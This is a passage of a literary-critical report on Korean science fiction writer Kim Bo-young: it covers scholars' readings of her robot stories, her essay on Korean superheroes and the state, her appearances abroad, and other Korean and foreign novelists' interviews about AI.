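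Lee So-yeon sees the same pattern in Kim Bo-young's book. The robots correspond to the people underground, and organic life to the alien organisms. In both books a go-between who understands each side ends the conflict. Lee compares Kay to Oedipus, who fought against the oracle's prophecy. She sees Kay as a typical modern individual, determined to protect the self by getting rid of whatever threatens it, and blames this attitude for the real ecological crisis. Kim writes that the burnt-out circuit was a part of Kay that might be called identity or self. Lee concludes that robots and humans can coexist only once the self has been destroyed. She supports this with the work of the feminist theorist Stacy Alaimo, who urges people to expose themselves to a damaged world and find pleasure in doing so.

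This fits 파견자들 better than 종의 기원담. Kay's reverence for humans burns out, leaving Kay freer than before. The humans' last order then frees every other robot. In 파견자들, Taerin's people join a shared mind, whereas Kim Bo-young's robots and humans remain two species that have made peace. Lee So-yeon quotes a line from near the end in which the speaker wants to live "on an equal footing" with the other side, which presupposes two separate parties.

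The pleasure Alaimo describes is even harder to find in Kay, who suffers agony before changing. Only the robots who worship humans enjoy losing themselves, and they are wired to do so. Kim's phrase for the settlement is "symbiosis no different from struggle". She first uses it for plants that can no longer survive on their own. A robot biologist suggests that these plants once made a pact with the creatures that ate them, turning most of their bodies into food in return for care and help in spreading their seed. This sounds like a description of crops that humans farm and eat.

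Kim Cho-yeop's "오래된 협약" comes closer to this bargain. Few of the human settlers on the planet Belata live past twenty-five, because the air contains a nerve poison. A common plant would cure them, but their religion forbids them to touch it. The plants are the planet's original inhabitants, and they gave off the poison. They took pity on the dying settlers and went into a long sleep to make the planet habitable, and the settlers promised to protect them in return. Here too each side gives something up without merging with the other. But Kim Cho-yeop's natives act out of pity, while Sia, as Lee So-yeon emphasises, is coolly determined that the human species should survive. Sia's people also give up a power that could have protected them, so the peace in Kim Bo-young's story depends on a change in who can command whom.

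### Do the machines matter for their own sake?

All three papers treat Kim's machines partly as a mirror for human society, Heo's most of all. Even when Heo praises Hun, it is for having become the most human character of all. Heo also cites an earlier critic, Lee Yang-sook, who found in Kim's AI robots a world where humans and nonhumans communicate, but Heo does not pursue the idea. Kang and Kim insist that Hun is different from the captain, then draw a lesson about differences among women and minorities. Lee So-yeon wants to extend sympathy to nonhuman creatures and even to objects, but in her reading the robots mostly represent modern humanity.

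Lee Haeng-mi's more recent study of AI and care for the elderly in Korean SF, *한국 SF의 인공지능과 공감의 아포리아* (2025), gives robots a more independent role. Lee argues that humans and robots cannot fully empathise with each other, and that a new kind of ethical relationship can begin from this, with each side contributing in its own way.

Kim's robots can themselves claim that nobody should have built them to obey. Lee So-yeon guesses, only in a parenthesis, that their makers installed something like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans and require them to follow orders. Her guess raises a hard question about the ending, since the last order works only because the robots have to obey it, and they therefore owe even their freedom to a human command.

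None of the three papers uses Kim Bo-young as a source on real AI systems. Kang and Kim mention AI assistants and AlphaGo, but only to explain why science fiction now feels close to everyday life. In "The Second Nanny", vast AIs called Fathers, formed from machines and the people connected to them, have killed some four billion humans. Kang and Kim focus on the gender of these mad rulers, since SF has so often imagined irrational, monstrous mothers. They do not ask whether anyone could build such AIs. Heo describes AI as the next stage in the history of the robot worker, without discussing any actual system.

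This emphasis is partly deliberate, since Kang and Kim's article appeared in a special feature on the posthuman, feminism and women's narratives. In the same feature, *포스트휴먼으로서의 여성과 테크노페미니즘* (Kim Mi-hyun, 2020), a study of Yoon I-hyeong and Kim Cho-yeop, describes an approach that focuses more on technology within feminism than on feminism within technology.

Lee So-yeon comes closest to commenting on real AI. She compares the robots' campaign against organic life to people's worries about toxic chemicals and the misuse of AI and gene editing. In her comparison, the robots stand for worried humans, and the humans they created stand for the dangerous technology.

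## The press, the lectures and the other writers asked about AI

Kim regularly speaks and gives interviews outside Korea, where her hosts tend to ask about Korean history and culture. A brief search of Korean sources found no lecture, panel or newspaper interview in which she discusses AI. The search did not cover every book fair, science museum or university, or two books in which she may well have written about it: her 2025 writing guide and *SF는 인류 종말에 반대합니다* ("Science Fiction Opposes the End of Humanity"), a 2019 book that she appears to have written with Park Sang Joon. Her fullest known remarks on AI are those she made to Lim in 2021. Since then, newspapers and magazines have asked several other novelists directly about AI.

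### Heroes who work for the state

Kim's 2024 essay, *Korean SF is Always Korean*, opens with a complaint about Octavia Butler, then argues more broadly that whatever a Korean writes is Korean. She means that writers have assumptions so familiar that they take them for universal until a foreigner finds them strange, not that their work contains folk costume, myths or traditional rituals.

Kim's main example is the superhero. When the Marvel films became popular in Korea, she heard of ambitious plans for a "Korean Avengers". She told one meeting, "Vigilantes don't suit Korea," and said a Korean superhero would become a public servant.

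In *Captain America: Civil War*, the heroes fall out over a plan to register and regulate them. According to Kim, American viewers see the heroes who support the plan as the villains, while Koreans cannot understand why Captain America objects to it. She attributes this to history. Settlers founded the United States, and many Americans still believe they need a gun to protect their families. Korea has had strong government since ancient times, and Kim jokes that even Korean ghosts file a complaint with the local governor instead of taking revenge themselves. The state takes every citizen's fingerprints and issues a number at birth, without which it is almost impossible to go to school, get a job or open a bank account.

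Kim finds the same attitude in "Hunter" stories, a popular type of Korean web novel that includes *Solo Leveling*. In these stories, monsters appear and ordinary people suddenly develop special powers. The new hunters go to a guild, take a test and receive a rank, and the guild sends out teams suited to the danger. If it sends a team somewhere too difficult and people die, readers blame the guild's management. She concludes that the main conflict in a Korean superhero story will come from weaknesses or contradictions in the system rather than from a powerful enemy.

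Kim's contrast with America is too simple, because *Civil War* is an American film and its advertising invited audiences to support either side. She also moves quickly from public servants to guilds without saying that the state runs the guilds. But her examples show that several Korean writers found regulation a natural subject.

She does not recommend state control either. In one of her examples, Yi Seoyoung's "Old Soldiers", superhumans employed by the government fight "the reds" and realise in old age that their enemies were labourers and union members like themselves. In another, Kim Ewhan's *Superhuman Now*, there is a vote on whether to give superhumans police powers.

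Kim does not extend the argument to AI or suggest that Koreans expect the state to license powerful machines as it would license heroes. Her subject is culture and colonial history, and the robots she mentions are in the comics she read when she was young. The first science fiction she read was Go Yoo Sung's *Robot King*, a series begun in 1977, in which Koreans hold a shamanic ceremony before someone pilots a robot for the first time.

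The essay is more useful as a guide to her own fiction. The crisis in "How Alike Are We" began when an official deleted some data, and by the third of the "On the Origin of Species" stories Kay runs the environment agency. In both, the trouble comes from inside the system, as Kim says it does in Korean stories.

### Speaking for Korea abroad

The last part of the essay, on colonialism, includes Kim's only known account of what she said at Utopiales, a large science fiction festival in Nantes, France. She was speaking about national tragedies when an audience member asked how science fiction could deal with colonialism. Kim answered that Korea can speak about it only from the position of the colonised, and must therefore tell more Korean stories.

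Kim thinks Korean writers have an advantage in science fiction because their country never had colonies. She had heard people say the opposite, calling science fiction the literature of empire. In her view, Koreans may not write well about conquering space, but they can write about aliens whose planet visitors from Earth have just claimed. Kim does not mention the robots in 종의 기원담 here, but they are in a similar position, since they face the return of a species that can give them orders.

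This exchange probably took place in November 2023. Utopiales' *Programme* (2023) lists Kim among that year's authors, along with Kim Stanley Robinson, Emily St. John Mandel and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan. The theme was "Transmission(s)", and the organisers suggested eight routes through the events for visitors with particular interests, including one on AI and the social and artistic questions it raises. Nothing in Kim's account connects her with the AI part of the festival.

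In October 2026 she was due to return with two other Korean writers, Park Seo-ryeon and Dolgi Min. Lee Kyung-min (2026) previewed the visit for the *Korea Times* in *Korean sci-fi writers bring imaginative worlds to major French festival*. The three were to take part in seven events and then meet readers at a Paris bookshop on 2 November. Their announced subjects were otherness, the body, humanity's relationship with nature, the logic of magic and the power of representation. AI was not among them, though a discussion of otherness or the body could easily have led to Hun. The festival also expected 53 scientists among its about 280 participants, which makes it one of the likelier places for a novelist to be asked about real AI.

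Kim has also toured Italy, where ADD has published at least two of her books, according to an essay in the Italian cultural magazine Doppiozero. She gives no date for the tour, but recalls that someone at an event noticed her standing with one hand over the other and asked whether this was a Buddhist stance. Her school had taught her to stand that way to be polite. Kim is not a Buddhist, but foreign critics sometimes call her work Buddhist. She suggests that this may be a matter of perspective, since books by Westerners seem very Christian to her even when their authors deny it.

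On 16 April 2026, the Korea Society in New York released a video interview with Kim about her career, in a series that has also featured Kim Cho-yeop and Cheon Seon-ran. The Korea Society's *Author Talks* (2026) introduces her as a pioneer and praises her fiction for its "surprisingly poignant reflections on posthuman existence". The phrase is closer to AI than any topic on the festival's list, but it describes her stories, and the society does not present her as someone with opinions about technology.

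Her hosts' aims partly explain these choices of subject. LTI Korea, which published the essay and announced the 2026 trip to France, exists to promote Korean literature, so it has much more reason to ask a novelist what is Korean about her work than to ask her about chatbots.

### Two interviews on one day

In November 2026 the Italian magazine *Panorama* interviewed seven Korean writers. In *Mostri, spade laser e amori oltre la morte*, Baroli (2026) presented them as the new voices of Korean literature after Han Kang's 2024 Nobel Prize. The interviews with Kim Bo-young and Kim Cho-yeop both appeared on 11 November, so readers can compare how one journalist presented the two writers.

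In the magazine interview *Kim Bo-young*, Baroli (2026) introduces Kim as one of the most important voices in South Korean science fiction and lists the subjects as science fiction, democracy, martial law, memory and Korean literature. The headline quotes Kim as saying that she could not have answered the magazine's questions if martial law had succeeded. She was referring to President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose it in December 2024.

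In the headline of Baroli's (2026) magazine article *Kim Cho-yeop*, Kim says the risk of AI is "the temptation to simplify everything". This danger lies in how people may be tempted to think, not in machines escaping control. Baroli begins with South Korea's reputation for adopting AI, robotics and biotechnology early, and asks what happens to people who cannot keep up or do not want to. He writes that Kim describes a future in which technology and progress do not necessarily make life better. The magazine thus treats her as an authority on what technological change does to people.

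The political news does not fully explain the difference. The next day's interview was with Hong Jiwoon, who had carried a lightsaber to a protest against martial law. *Hong Jiwoon* (Baroli, 2026) lists AI among his subjects, along with capitalism and democracy. Such lists give only the main topics, so Kim Bo-young may also have talked about AI. But the magazine chose to present her, the writer of "How Alike Are We", as a witness to Korean democracy, and to put AI in Kim Cho-yeop's headline.

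### Novelists as users and critics of AI

Some Korean writers were asked about AI because they had used it. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Neofiction published *Manifesto*, a collection of stories that seven science fiction writers had each written with the chatbot. The Korea Herald's *7 novelists explore creativity with ChatGPT in 'Manifesto'* (2023) calls it the first book of fiction in Korea to name ChatGPT as its official author. The seven writers were Chae Kang D., Jeon Yun-ho, Kim Dal-young, Nappelganger, Oh So-young, Shin Jo-ha and Yoon Y. K. They began on 7 February and finished within a month, and the broadcaster KBS made a documentary about the project.

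The writers' opinions of ChatGPT varied. Kim Dal-young, who is also a physics professor, admired one description of a girl's braided hair but generally found it a "diligent copycat". Oh So-young, a defector from North Korea, was writing about a defector who hears from her brother across the border. ChatGPT kept returning to the "longing" between the two Koreas, though she had not asked for it. Shin Jo-ha, a lawyer, thought it missed the nuances of words such as "hypocritical". Yoon Y. K. also found clichés in its writing but could turn them into an interesting story with a little work. She expected ChatGPT to "give wings" to writers who used it well.

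The newspaper treated the seven as early users who could report on a new tool. Their first-hand knowledge was of the ChatGPT of early 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Chae Kang D. thought authors might soon have to state in a preface whether they had used AI, much as food labels list ingredients. That prediction is less dated because it does not depend on how well the chatbot wrote.

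In October 2024, the novelist and former newspaper reporter Chang Kang-myoung was a guest in a monthly column on AI and art run by Kim Dae-sik, an electrical engineering professor at the Korean science university KAIST, and the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon. In Asia Economy's *Jang Kangmyeong's Thoughts on Machines, Humans, and Stories*, which spells his name differently, he says that AI is unlikely ever to be conscious as humans are. He thinks even a conscious AI would not understand what it means to have a body, feel pain and know that life is finite. He says he loves human frailty and wants to preserve it, but does not claim that it is superior.

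Chang also thinks people should start with needs, such as feeding hungry children, and then build technology to meet them. In his view, developers instead work mainly for defence or profit, sometimes just for fun, and look for good uses afterwards. He objects to the usual question of what we should do if AI changes the world in some way, because it treats that future as settled.

He says little to support his view of machine consciousness. His point about priorities is stronger because it holds whatever AI turns out to be able to do. The column presented him as an authority on both subjects, and most of all on stories and what makes people human.

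"How Alike Are We" offers a test of what Chang says about bodies, because Kim gives the AI Hun the body that Chang thinks AI lacks. Hun learns something about human life from having a body but still does not understand why people care so much about gender, so a body alone does not make it think like a human.

Kim did not take up the subject of AlphaGo when Lim raised it, whereas Chang was preparing a nonfiction book with the working title "AlphaGo Part 2". He wanted to describe the strange things that had happened among Go players since AI arrived, as a warning that other fields would change in similar ways. The book, published in 2025, gave him standing to speak about AI apart from his novels, because he had studied a profession that AI had already transformed.

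Ken Liu, the Chinese-American author of *The Paper Menagerie*, is much more optimistic. Asia Economy's *Is Technology a Threat to Humanity in the AI Era?* reports on his press conference in Seoul on 15 September 2025. Liu said that technology completes humanity, and that it is as hard to understand people without it as to understand ants without an anthill. He responded to the complaint that AI plagiarises human work by saying that artists have a right to payment, but he was more interested in new arts that people could not create without AI.

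Liu's comparison supports the claim that making tools is part of human nature, but it doesn't answer Chang's question about who decides which tools to make, and for what purpose. That question doesn't arise for ants, because they don't have to choose between building for the whole colony and building for the profit of a few members.

The newspaper treated Liu as an authority on technology and human nature in general. He has worked as a programmer at Microsoft, though Kim also has a technical background, in games. The question did not depend on his having written about AI, since the story the newspaper discussed at length, "The Paper Menagerie", is about a son and his immigrant mother. By 2025, it seems, a science fiction writer interviewed in Seoul could expect a question about AI whatever the book was about, so it would be surprising if no Korean reporter had ever asked Kim one.
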